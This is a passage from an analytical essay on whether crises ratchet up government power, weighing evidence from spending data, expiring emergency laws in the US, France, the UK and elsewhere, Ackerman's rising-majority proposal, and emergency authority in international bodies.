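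Durevall and Henrekson's own data cover a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006 for Sweden and from 1830 to 2006 for the United Kingdom. They began by plotting the spending share against its previous peak and looking for sharp rises without a comparable fall afterwards. The First World War left a visible jump in both countries. After the Second World War, a British jump appears only if one ignores the underlying trend, and in Sweden the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s obscured any lasting effect of the war.

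Earlier wars produced no such lasting rise in spending. The British spending share dropped sharply when the Crimean War ended, and the Swedish share did the same around 1810, after peace with France and Russia. In both countries the share was lower in the 1910s than in the first half of the nineteenth century. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish figures before 1914 omit transfer payments and the early British ones cover only central government, but neither omission would hide a large ratchet in total central spending on war.

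The long nineteenth-century decline in British spending makes it hard to choose a prewar trend, and the choice determines how large Britain's ratchet appears. A line fitted to spending from 1830 slopes downward into 1913, so the gap between the line and actual spending after the First World War looks very large. A line that begins in the 1870s slopes upward and leaves a smaller gap. One that begins in the late 1890s is steeper still, partly because the Boer War raised spending at the turn of the century.

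Asking what else makes spending grow is one way to avoid drawing a line by eye. The German economist Adolph Wagner predicted in the nineteenth century that government spending would take a larger share of national income as a country became richer. Durevall and Henrekson found that this held in Britain from the 1860s to 1913, more weakly in Sweden over the same years, and in both countries from 1920 to the early 1970s. After that, incomes kept rising but the spending share did not rise with them.

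They found a stable relationship for the whole period since 1920 only after adding the dependency ratio, the number of people under 20 or over 64 divided by the number aged 20 to 64. A government that pays for schools and pensions spends more when there are more children and pensioners. Much of the growth that looks like the legacy of two wars may therefore come from rising incomes and an aging population. But this adjustment can also remove part of a real ratchet. Pensioners cost the government money only because it once agreed to pay them, and in the United States it did so during the Depression. If a crisis creates a program and aging then makes it expensive, the expense will appear in a statistical model as an effect of aging.

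Other economists have searched the British data from 1836 for structural breaks, dates when the behavior of the spending ratio changes by more than its usual variation would explain. They estimated the dates from the data instead of choosing them in advance, and found four breaks. Two coincide with major social upheavals, as Peacock and Wiseman would predict, but the other two do not, so upheavals seem to matter but don't account for every break.

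Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan drew different conclusions from the same chart of Swedish government spending. Cowen had argued against Higgs that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet still ended up with one of the largest governments in the rich world. In an exchange on Econlib (2014), Caplan replied that Sweden went through the wartime crisis even though it stayed out of the fighting. Its government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points in the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States. Cowen answered that the chart contradicts Higgs, because spending fell back to its long-run trend once the war ended. Caplan thought the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s and that some of the wartime increase had stayed.

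Sweden is a poor control group, as Caplan argues, because a neutral country that rearms for fear of invasion is also responding to an emergency. But Cowen is right that a temporary spike is not evidence of a ratchet. Neither can settle their disagreement from the chart, because they disagree about where the trend began.

### Recessions and expansions

Durevall and Henrekson test for an asymmetry with an equation that lets spending respond differently to good and bad times. In slightly simplified notation, and without the random error, it is:

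gsₜ = a₀ + a₁gsₜ₋₁ + bₚPₜ + bₙNₜ

The symbols mean the following:

- gsₜ is the logarithm of public spending as a share of GDP in year t, and gsₜ₋₁ is the same figure for the year before.
- Pₜ is the amount by which the logarithm of real GDP per person exceeds its trend in a good year. In a bad year it is zero.
- Nₜ is the amount by which it falls short of the trend in a bad year, written as a negative number. In a good year it is zero.
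- bₚ and bₙ are the responses of the spending share to good and bad times.
- a₁ is the part of last year's share that carries over, and a₀ is a constant.

Both responses are normally negative because the spending share rises when output falls. A ratchet requires bₚ to be greater than bₙ, so bₚ must be closer to zero when both are negative.

Suppose a government spends 40 percent of GDP, bₚ is −0.5, bₙ is −1.5, and last year's share carries over in full, so that a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 0. In a recession, output per person falls 2 percent below trend. The equation adds −1.5 × −0.02, or 0.03, to the logarithm of the share, raising the share from 40 to about 41.2 percent. The next year, output per person is 2 percent above trend, so the equation subtracts 0.01 and the share falls to about 40.8 percent. The two deviations from trend cancel out, but the government's share of GDP is about 0.8 percentage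 points higher than before the recession. Ten such cycles would raise it to almost 49 percent. If bₚ and bₙ had both been −1, the share would have returned to 40 percent after every cycle.

The result depends heavily on a₁. If only 0.8 of any deviation carries over from one year to the next, the same cycles eventually stop pushing the share higher, and it fluctuates between about 41.6 and 42.5 percent. The asymmetry is as strong as before, but it raises the share by only about two percentage points, however many recessions follow.

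Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found something similar in 22 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, between 1975 and 1998. They measured spending by central governments and social security funds as a share of GDP. The share rose by 1.77 percent of its level when a country's growth was one percentage point below its own average, but fell by only 0.74 percent when growth was one point above. One year of each therefore left the share 1.03 percent higher, which is about 0.4 percentage points for a government that spends 40 percent of GDP.

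In good years these governments' spending grew more slowly than output on average, so its share of output fell, but not by enough to reverse the rise during recessions. Buchanan and Wagner would instead expect governments to spend the proceeds of a boom. The asymmetry between good years and recessions was strongest in transfers and subsidies and statistically insignificant in capital spending. It was no stronger under coalition and minority governments, although many economists had expected such governments to find it harder to refuse spending demands.

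The accumulated effect was about 2 percent of GDP. Average spending in these countries rose by 8.5 points between 1974 and 1998, so the asymmetry can explain roughly a quarter of the increase. Its size varied widely between countries. Hercowitz and Strawczynski found a positive effect in 16 of the 22, but it was significant only in the United States, Canada and Japan, which they attribute to the small number of recessions in 23 years of data. The United States had one of the strongest asymmetries, yet its central government spending fell from 21.0 percent of GDP in 1975 to 19.8 percent in 1998, so other forces evidently reduced spending by more than recessions raised it.

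Durevall and Henrekson adapted this approach to their longer series, adding further lags because budgets respond slowly. They report the difference between the long-run responses to good and bad times, which should be positive if there is a ratchet. The last column gives the probability of getting so large a difference by chance if there were really none:

| Country and period | Difference | Probability |
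|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1803–1913 | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| Sweden, 1923–1936 | 1.78 | 0.38 |
| Sweden, 1923–2006 | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| UK, 1833–1913 | 3.24 | 0.13 |
| UK, 1923–1936 | 2.45 | 0.005 |
| UK, 1948–2006 | 2.74 | 0.08 |
| UK, 1923–2006 | −0.45 | 0.64 |

Only the estimate for interwar Britain is statistically significant at the usual level, and it is based on just fourteen years of data. The estimate for postwar Britain comes close, and the effect there would be large. Durevall and Henrekson calculate that the asymmetry added nearly 10 percentage points to the spending share between 1948 and 1984, or 70 percent of its growth. But the asymmetry arose because spending rose quickly in good times, which is nearly the opposite of a crisis ratchet and fits Wagner's prediction about rising incomes better than Bird's or Higgs's accounts.

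Durevall and Henrekson's method may hide some effects. They estimate the trend in output with a statistical filter that adjusts to the data, so if a slump lasts for several years, part of it becomes the trend, and the equation treats those years as closer to normal than they were. This matters little for a short recession but could matter a good deal for the 1930s.

A modest cyclical asymmetry probably existed in many rich countries in the last quarter of the twentieth century. It does not explain the long-run growth of government, and Hercowitz and Strawczynski never claimed it did.

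### Crises that shrink government

Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, doubted the assumption in the studies of wars and recessions that governments facing the same shock will respond in much the same way. Using data on 69 countries, they found that government size and regulation increased more under left-wing governments after crises of economic growth between 1975 and 2015.

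This finding may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, several of which found that crises lead to deregulation and smaller government. If left-wing governments expand the state in a crisis and right-wing governments do not, the result of a study that ignores ideology will depend on which parties were in power in its sample.

Bjørnskov and Rode also looked for ratchets and found that, on average, later governments of a different persuasion did not undo the crisis measures. A right-wing government that inherited a larger state from a left-wing predecessor tended to leave it in place. *And Yet It Grows* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that rollbacks seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth.

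That conclusion has since weakened, however. In *And Yet It Grows*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2016) reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in every policy area they examined, using data from 68 countries up to 2010. The published article, which adds one country and five years of data, reports "some evidence" and says that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent. The later wording is more reliable. The test is also less demanding than Higgs's. A right-wing government's failure to reverse a measure shows that the measure lasted, but the country might have adopted it anyway a few years later.

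Sweden is the best-documented case of a government that did not emerge larger from a crisis. Its public spending as a share of GDP peaked in 1982 and again in 1993, both times in an economic crisis, and fell after each peak. Some of that fall was automatic, because in a slump the government pays more unemployment benefits while GDP shrinks, and both effects reverse when people return to work. But this recovery alone would only have restored the old level, and the share was 54.3 percent in 2006, down from 60 percent in 1980. In the early 1990s Sweden reformed its public pensions, capping payments and tying them to total wages in the economy. Durevall and Henrekson note that many observers had seen the harmful effects of high taxes by the mid-1970s, but that it took severe crises to bring spending down.

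India in 1991 is a clearer example of a government reducing its scope, because it gave up control over specific decisions. When the country had nearly run out of foreign exchange, its new government abolished most of the licenses that companies had needed for decades to open or expand a factory.

Higgs's own mechanisms can explain such cases. In an emergency people demand action and officials have more freedom, but neither determines whether officials add controls or remove them. They can add controls when the public blames the market for the crisis, as it did in the 1930s, and remove them when the public blames the controls or lenders refuse to keep financing them. Supporters of the old controls then face the same disadvantages that opponents of an emergency program usually face. Once the licenses are gone, for example, supporters have to win a vote to bring them back.

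Wars rarely lead governments to cut back, since a government at war needs resources at once and can seldom get them by doing less. A sample of wars will therefore tend to show expansions, while a sample of debt and currency crises will include many liberalizations. Sweden also fits the finding that rollback comes in periods of growth, because the crisis prompted the reforms but most of the fall in the spending share came during the recovery.

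### Spending since 2008

*And Yet It Grows* reports that practically every high-income country affected by the 2008 financial crisis raised public spending at first. Many OECD governments then turned to reducing their deficits. In the United States, federal spending rose from about 19 percent of GDP in fiscal 2007 to 24 percent in 2009, then fell to 20 percent by 2014. The retirement of the baby boomers would have raised spending somewhat even without the crisis. There may have been a small ratchet in total spending, but it is too small to separate from the effect of aging.

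The Covid-19 pandemic caused a much larger spike. Federal spending rose from about 21 percent of GDP in fiscal 2019 to 31 percent in 2020, then fell to about 23 percent by 2025. More than half of the remaining increase of about two points is interest on the federal debt, which does not pay for new activities. Interest rose from under 2 percent of GDP to slightly over 3. Some of it is on the trillions of dollars the government borrowed for pandemic relief, and some reflects older debt and the higher interest rates that came after 2021.

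Five years is too short to tell whether the pandemic had a ratchet effect, because a gap can take more than a decade to close. The figures do rule out a crude version of the theory, in which government keeps most of what it gains in an emergency, because about four-fifths of the increase had disappeared by 2025.

### What spending leaves out

Higgs has long complained that such studies test a theory he does not hold. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a 2008 post on the blog Liberty and Power, he says that economists dismissed his idea mostly because they thought it was only about spending. Others, he says, either removed wars and depressions from the data as outliers or treated them as random noise around a trend. He argues that these events changed how people thought and acted afterward, so removing them discards the evidence.

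Public spending is an imperfect measure of a government's authority because the two can move in opposite directions. When the United States ended the draft in 1973, the government gave up a power, but its spending on military pay rose. Conversely, if a city closes its sewage plant and orders every household to treat its own waste, the city spends less but demands more of its residents. In Sweden, tax revenue rose during the 1980s and 1990s, but so did the country's scores for economic freedom, which partly reflect how little the government regulates.

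Higgs argues that the Second World War left a legacy that "no econometrician can tease out of a statistical time series". He cites Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, which describes the generation of Americans who worked in the War Department and other agencies during the war. According to Hodgson, government service gave these ambitious lawyers and academics a taste for power, and they kept their wartime contacts and beliefs after they went home. Many of them ran American foreign policy for decades.

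He is probably right that a spending series could not reveal it. But a theory about attitudes rather than spending still needs a test that could prove it wrong. Historians could try comparing Stimson's recruits with similar lawyers and academics who spent the war in private practice or at a university. If both groups held the same views about American power in 1955, wartime government work probably made little difference. If the recruits were keener on intervention, historians would still need to find out whether they had volunteered because they already thought that way.

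Regulations are easier to count than attitudes. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* presents annual data on regulatory restrictions in each American state from 2018 to 2020 to study whether pandemic rules became permanent. These counts measure the scope of government more closely than budgets do, but a rule about the wording of a sign may count as much as one that closes every restaurant. Because the data end in 2020, they can show only the expansion. Researchers need the same counts for years after the emergency to find out which restrictions remained.

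Another obstacle is that Higgs reasonably limits his claim to the United States since the Progressive Era, the reform period around 1900. Evidence from other countries, such as nineteenth-century Britain or postwar Sweden, therefore can't refute or support it. Anyone who applies his theory to other governments or to international bodies has to defend it separately for those cases.

Within the United States, a fair test would start by listing every power that Congress and the president created in a particular crisis, before checking which of them survived. It would count against Higgs's argument if nearly all of them had ended within a few years and most of the survivors had gone unused. It would also count against his argument if the important survivors had already been moving toward adoption before the crisis. For example, if members of Congress had proposed the ICC's emergency power over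 freight cars in bills before 1917, and those bills had been gaining support, the war would deserve much less of the credit for it.

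## Emergency laws: expiry, renewal and repeal

Emergency laws show who gained a power, when, and until what date, so researchers can follow one power through a crisis and afterwards. In 1973 a US Senate investigation found four national emergencies that nobody had ended, according to GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act*. The oldest was the banking emergency Roosevelt declared in 1933. The others dated from the Korean War in 1950, a postal strike in 1970 and the inflation of 1971. By one count, as many as 500 provisions of federal law depended on a declared emergency, and members of Congress worried that a declaration made for one purpose could activate all of them.

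### The National Emergencies Act

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies after two years, with exceptions for a few statutes, and set rules for new emergencies. A president must name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless he publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress during the preceding 90 days. The original act also let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature, and required them to consider doing so every six months.

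All three safeguards failed, according to *Emergency Powers*, an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University. Presidents routinely renew emergencies, which takes only a signature. Congress ignored the six-monthly reviews for more than 40 years. It lost the resolution procedure in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot make law without giving the president a chance to veto it. Under a 1985 amendment to the act, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency over the president's objection.

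The change decided the outcome in 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the 1976 procedure, the emergency would have ended the day the Senate voted. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Weitzman (2021) argues that the original procedure was constitutional on a less formal reading of the 1983 ruling, and that replacing it undermined the whole act.

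Congress can still end an emergency that the president no longer wants to defend. In 2023 the House voted 229 to 197, and the Senate 68 to 23, to end the national emergency over Covid-19. President Joe Biden had opposed the resolution, but he signed it a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

### Hundreds of renewals

The number of US national emergencies in force has grown. A Congressional Research Service tally, reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019), listed 30 on February 1, 2019. Little (2025) put the number at around 40 in January 2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later counted 48. Presidents declare and revoke emergencies too often for any count to stay exact for long, but about fifty is a reasonable estimate for today.

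The oldest US national emergency still in effect began in November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, most recently in November 2025.

The total number of emergencies can grow even when many of them end. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives the history of each one, including 33 that US presidents declared between November 1979 and September 14, 2001. By June 2026, presidents had revoked 22 of these, one had expired, and nine were still in force. The remaining one, a second emergency over Iran declared in April 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended.

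Emergencies in this group therefore do end, at an average rate of about 5 percent a year, but the annual deadline is almost never the reason. The emergency over South Africa ended in 1991 and the one over Libya in 2004. The dates imply more than 400 renewals, and presidents let only one emergency expire, in 2013. It protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and a new emergency declared in 2012 already covered the same property. In 2018 the White House renewed another Iranian emergency two months late, and the government carried on as if it had never lapsed.

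Some of the revocations were mergers. In November 1994, President Bill Clinton replaced two emergencies about weapons proliferation with a broader one that is still in force. One of the two had replaced an earlier emergency that September. Counting declarations therefore overstates how much authority presidents have given up. It also overstates how much they have gained, because most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and Congress might well have authorized many of those sanctions by ordinary law. The list is good evidence that a power does not end just because its holder must renew it each year, but weaker evidence that presidents' total authority ratchets upward.

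### Tariffs under an emergency law

Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which descends from the First World War statute that Roosevelt used to close the banks. Congress limited the old statute to wartime and gave presidents separate peacetime powers to use against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A House report that led to the law described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quoted that passage against Trump's use of IEEPA.

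For almost fifty years no president used IEEPA to impose a tariff. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under both. The initial rates were 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 percent on most Chinese goods and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, according to *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026).

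Importers and several states sued, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the majority distinguished that power from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* estimates that the ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected.

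This was a large rollback, though a narrow one in law. The Court ruled on what an emergency allows a president to do, and left him free to declare and renew emergencies. For example, Trump had expanded the Iranian emergency of 1995 by an order of February 6, 2026. On the day of the ruling he modified that order while ending various tariffs, but on March 2 he renewed the emergency itself. Within hours of the ruling, he also replaced some of the lost tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Unlike the emergency tariffs, tariffs under that section are capped at 15 percent and limited to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

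### What a default rule does

An expiry date can make an emergency power much less likely to survive if several bodies must agree to renew it. Suppose a house, a senate and a president must all consent to any change in the law, and each independently favors keeping the power with probability 0.6. If the power is permanent, it ends only when all three want to end it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so the power has a 93.6 percent chance of surviving a review. If the power lapses unless all three renew it, its chance of surviving is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

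The three bodies hold the same opinions in both cases, but after five reviews the permanent power would have about a 72 percent chance of still existing, compared with less than 0.05 percent for the lapsing one.

The advantage of an expiry date shrinks as support for the power rises:

| Chance that each body favors keeping the power | Permanent power survives one review | Lapsing power survives one review |
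|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 97.0% |

The effect of the default also depends on the three bodies deciding independently. If they always take the same side, because one party controls them or the same attack has frightened them, both kinds of power have a 60 percent chance of surviving and the default makes no difference.

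Annual renewal under the National Emergencies Act meets neither condition, because the president both uses the emergency powers and decides alone whether to renew them. A power that a legislature has to renew is a more interesting test.

### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order any business or other organization to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. The section was one of sixteen surveillance provisions set to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent and gave section 215 a new expiry date, which it then kept extending.

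Congress extended the section nine times, twice by attaching the extension to a spending bill. If each extension had had a 21.6 percent chance of passing, the chance of nine in a row would have been about one in a million. Evidently the House, the Senate and the president favored renewal far more strongly than in the example or did not decide independently, and probably both were true. For more than a decade, the expiry date gave critics an occasion to object but had little other effect.

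The expiry date on section 215 of the Patriot Act became more useful after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed in June 2013 that the agency was using the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized this. The section lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored it the next day without the bulk collection. The House had passed the bill by 338 votes to 88, and the Senate passed it by 67 to 32. Besides keeping or ending a power, legislators can strike this kind of bargain, in which opponents use a deadline to get a narrower law.

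On March 15, 2020, the section lapsed again. The House had voted 278 to 136 for a renewal, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16. Trump threatened a veto, the two houses never agreed on a text, and Congress did not restore the power. Large majorities in both houses had wanted to keep it in some form, and a permanent power would have stayed in force despite the same disagreement.

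The FBI kept an older power to get records from hotels, storage companies, car rental firms and transport carriers, and it can still use section 215 in investigations that began before the lapse. Congress had kept an expiry date on section 215 but made fourteen other provisions permanent in 2006, and those remain in force.

### France after November 2015

France declared a state of emergency on November 14, 2015, the day after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. A 1955 law let the government do this for twelve days, after which only parliament could extend it. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. The police could now search homes without a judge's permission, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day without charge.

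The French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. President François Hollande announced on July 14, 2016, that it would end later that month, but that evening a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. The National Assembly then voted 489 to 26 for another six months. The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, almost two years after it began.

By then parliament had put weaker versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law, through a bill the Assembly passed by 415 votes to 127. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, though to an area no smaller than a municipality. They could still search homes, but only with a judge's permission. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

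This is close to Higgs's pattern, in which state power jumps and then falls, but not to its earlier level. It is uncertain how much of the lasting increase came from the November attacks, because France had already passed a counterterrorism law in 2014 and an intelligence law in July 2015, and its police would probably have gained some powers anyway. But the episode shows a weakness in expiry dates that the probabilities leave out. Parliament let the emergency end because it had already copied some of the emergency powers into a law that did not depend on an emergency.

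### The UK Coronavirus Act

The UK's Coronavirus Act became law on March 25, 2020, after less than a week in Parliament and without a recorded vote on its main stages in the House of Commons. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years, and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Members could accept or reject these powers only as a package. The Commons voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, then approved them without a recorded vote in October 2021.

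The reviews were routine, but most of the powers did end. Ministers dropped some early, including a power to detain people who might be infectious, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. A few, such as wider use of video links in criminal courts, lasted six months longer while Parliament wrote permanent replacements.

The expiry of the Coronavirus Act did not remove the main power ministers had used to impose lockdowns in England, which came from a permanent public health law of 1984. Scottish ministers had no equivalent law and relied on the Coronavirus Act for their lockdowns. Before their powers expired, the Scottish Parliament gave them permanent powers to make public health regulations in a future epidemic. After the act expired, ministers in England had roughly the same powers as in 2019, while Scottish ministers had lasting new ones, though these mostly brought Scotland into line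 with England.

### Emergencies in other countries

In 2021, 166 of 180 national constitutions had emergency provisions, and 123 allowed the government to suspend constitutional rights, according to a database cited in *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Law Association. Many constitutions also set time limits that only a special procedure can extend.

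Governments have often prolonged states of emergency. Ireland's official emergency lasted almost 56 years, until 1995. Syria's lasted from 1963 to 2011, and Algeria's lasted 19 years. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. Binder and colleagues drew on notes about selected countries, so these cases don't show how long emergencies usually last.

The formal end of an emergency can have little effect. In November 2014 Nigeria's House of Representatives refused to extend the state of emergency in three northeastern states, where the army was fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram. The Senate never resolved the matter, and a US government report found that the lapse had "little to no effect" on daily operations there. In Türkiye, the emergency that followed the attempted coup of July 2016 lasted two years. The government issued 32 emergency decrees, dismissed more than 125,000 public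 employees and made about 1,000 permanent changes to national laws. Counting the end of Türkiye's emergency as a rollback would overlook these permanent changes.

Covid-19 allows a better comparison, because almost every government faced the same threat within a few months. Not all of them declared an emergency. Kenya and Nepal relied on existing public health laws, and Papua New Guinea passed a new one. Among those that did declare one, the duration varied widely:

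| Country | Covid-19 emergency in force | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March–June 2020; October 2020–May 2021 | 3 months, then 6 |
| Italy | January 2020–March 2022 | 26 months |
| Thailand | March 2020–September 2022 | 30 months |
| United States | March 2020–April 2023 | 37 months |
| Philippines | March 2020–July 2023 | 40 months |

These five emergencies are not a representative sample, but all of them ended, which is evidence against the view that emergency powers rarely end. The length of an emergency is also a poor guide to how restrictive it was. By 2023 the American emergency mostly kept administrative waivers in place, while Spain's first emergency had confined people to their homes.

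In the spring of 2020, Spain's government needed the lower house to approve each two-week extension of its Covid-19 emergency. The first extension passed 321 to 0. The sixth and last passed by only 177 to 155, and the government let the emergency end on June 21. Infections had fallen by then, so frequent review may not have been what ended the emergency. Still, the votes show that renewals need not become routine when the measures are burdensome and the deadlines short. During a second emergency, the lower house approved a six-month extension in a single vote, and Spain's Constitutional Court later ruled that extension unconstitutional.

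Hungary is the clearest case of a government keeping its emergency powers after the Covid-19 emergency ended. In May 2022, shortly before that emergency expired, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighboring country. The government declared one over the war in Ukraine and continued to rule by decree. Binder and colleagues also name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Romania as places where powers or military roles from the pandemic became institutionalized.

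### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed in 2004 that each renewal of an emergency should be harder to pass than the one before. He expected terrorist attacks to recur every few years, each leaving behind a new layer of repressive law. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could approve two or three months of emergency powers. The next two months would require 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

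A small minority could therefore end an emergency after about half a year. Ackerman thought this would also restrain officials from the start, because a president who expects to need opposition votes later has a reason to avoid abuses. Legislators could vote for the emergency at first, when opposing it would be most politically damaging, and withdraw their support later. Opposition members would hold a majority on the oversight committees and see all the documents, so that legislators could judge whether the emergency measures were working.

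South Africa's constitution already has a simple rule that makes an emergency harder to extend over time. A majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60 percent of all members. Ackerman admired the rule but noted that the ruling party then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own.

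Real votes suggest that his higher thresholds would have stopped some renewals and not others. The last column of this table assumes the shorter of his initial periods:

| Vote to extend emergency powers | For–against | Share of those voting | Share of all members | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, November 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| France, February 2016 | 212–31 | 87% | 37% | 60% |
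| Spain, June 2020 | 177–155 | 53% | 51% | 60% |
| France, July 2016 | 489–26 | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| UK, March 2021 | 484–76 | 86% | 74% | 80% |

Spain's last extension would have failed. France's extension after the Nice attack would have passed by either measure, which Ackerman would accept, since he wanted emergencies to continue if attacks continued. The results of the French vote of February 2016 and the British vote depend on whether absent members count as opponents. More members would presumably have attended if their votes had been needed, so the table is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a rising threshold has little effect when the main opposition party supports the government.

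The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that once the law offers a special category for emergencies, politicians will find it hard not to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few legislators would want to tell the victims' families that the attack did not qualify. They also argued that half a year is not short. If attacks came every five years, as Ackerman feared, the country would spend about a tenth of its time in an emergency. Finally, they thought Ackerman's proposed powers, mainly mass detention, were the wrong kind. They expected patient intelligence work to prevent more attacks, and that work requires narrow, lasting powers.

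They also doubted whether an American statute could bind later Congresses to supermajorities. In the United States, Ackerman's plan would probably be an ordinary law, which a simple majority could usually repeal with the president's support. An 80 percent threshold would then restrain only a majority that was unwilling to be seen changing the rules.

Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that if frightened legislators cannot be trusted to protect civil liberties, as Ackerman holds, they seem unlikely to adopt his limits or to keep them after the next attack. This objection is strongest for laws written in a panic. It applies less to South Africa's rule, which was adopted in calmer times, after the abuses of apartheid, and placed in a constitution that is harder to amend than an ordinary law.

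In *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman defended a limited state of emergency as an alternative to treating terrorism as a war, which he thought would permanently damage basic rights. Under his scheme, detainees would wait 45 to 60 days for a hearing on the evidence, though those who turned out to be innocent would receive compensation. A review in *The New York Review of Books* objected that the plan would let officials detain thousands of suspects without showing a court any evidence against them.

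According to the same review, officials could still claim extraordinary powers under other laws. France's parliament did something similar in 2017 by moving the main emergency powers into ordinary law, with the support of 77 percent of the votes cast in the Assembly. That share would have been too small for a late renewal under Ackerman's rule, but an ordinary law needed only a majority.

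## How international bodies gain emergency powers and lose them

Ackerman's plan assumes a constitution that sets out who can declare an emergency and who can end it. Few international organizations have such rules. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, suggests that their founders did not expect them to become powerful enough to need them. The UN Security Council comes closest to having them. Once it has found a threat to international peace, the UN Charter lets it impose sanctions or authorize force. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. Most other bodies have no set procedure for taking on emergency powers or giving them up.

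### Three routes to new authority

Member states can grant a power formally, by amending a treaty or voting under its existing rules. In 2013, EU governments agreed unanimously to make the European Central Bank (ECB) the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also took on new duties after 2008 with its members' approval. Formal grants are usually slow, but they leave a record of what each government agreed to.

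Kreuder-Sonnen describes two explanations for mission creep. In the principal-agent account, the founding agreement has gaps and the staff know more about the daily work than the governments do, so the staff can extend their tasks in steps too small to provoke a reaction. In the other account, officials who work on a problem for years come to define it in ways that call for more of their own work, and they may sincerely think this is what the governments wanted.

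An authority leap is fast and public. When the ECB began buying government bonds during the euro crisis, it wanted people to notice, because its intervention could calm investors only if they knew about it. Kreuder-Sonnen says that a body making such a leap takes over functions that belonged to other institutions and overrides rights that states or individuals normally have.

An international body has no police force to make states obey it, and its largest members can cut its funding. Kreuder-Sonnen therefore expects a leap in its authority only if the most powerful members at least tacitly agree. They may act through a body on which they sit, as the United States did at the Security Council in 2001. They may work through an organization's staff, as creditor governments did when EU and IMF officials set the terms of loans to Greece. Or the staff may act on their own while most powerful states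 tolerate it, as officials of the World Health Organization (WHO) did during the SARS epidemic of 2003.

The WHO's travel warnings that year covered parts of China, despite the Chinese government's fierce objections. So the "support" of powerful states may mean only that nobody able to stop the body tried hard enough. This makes the condition difficult to refute, since any successful expansion of authority will seem to have had enough support. A better test would establish what the powerful governments wanted before the body acted.

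The same power can also be gained in more than one way. In 2010, euro-area governments began lending to countries close to default, despite doubts about whether EU law allowed it. In 2011, they agreed to amend the EU treaty to permit a permanent fund for such loans. They had already been using the power for a year, although the amendment on its own looks like a formal grant of it.

### Why tasks go to existing bodies

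On the weekend before May 10, 2010, EU governments agreed to create the European Financial Stability Facility, a company that would borrow money and lend it to euro-area countries in trouble. It was set up in June and sold its first bonds in January 2011. The ECB announced its own bond-buying program on May 10 and started buying the same day.

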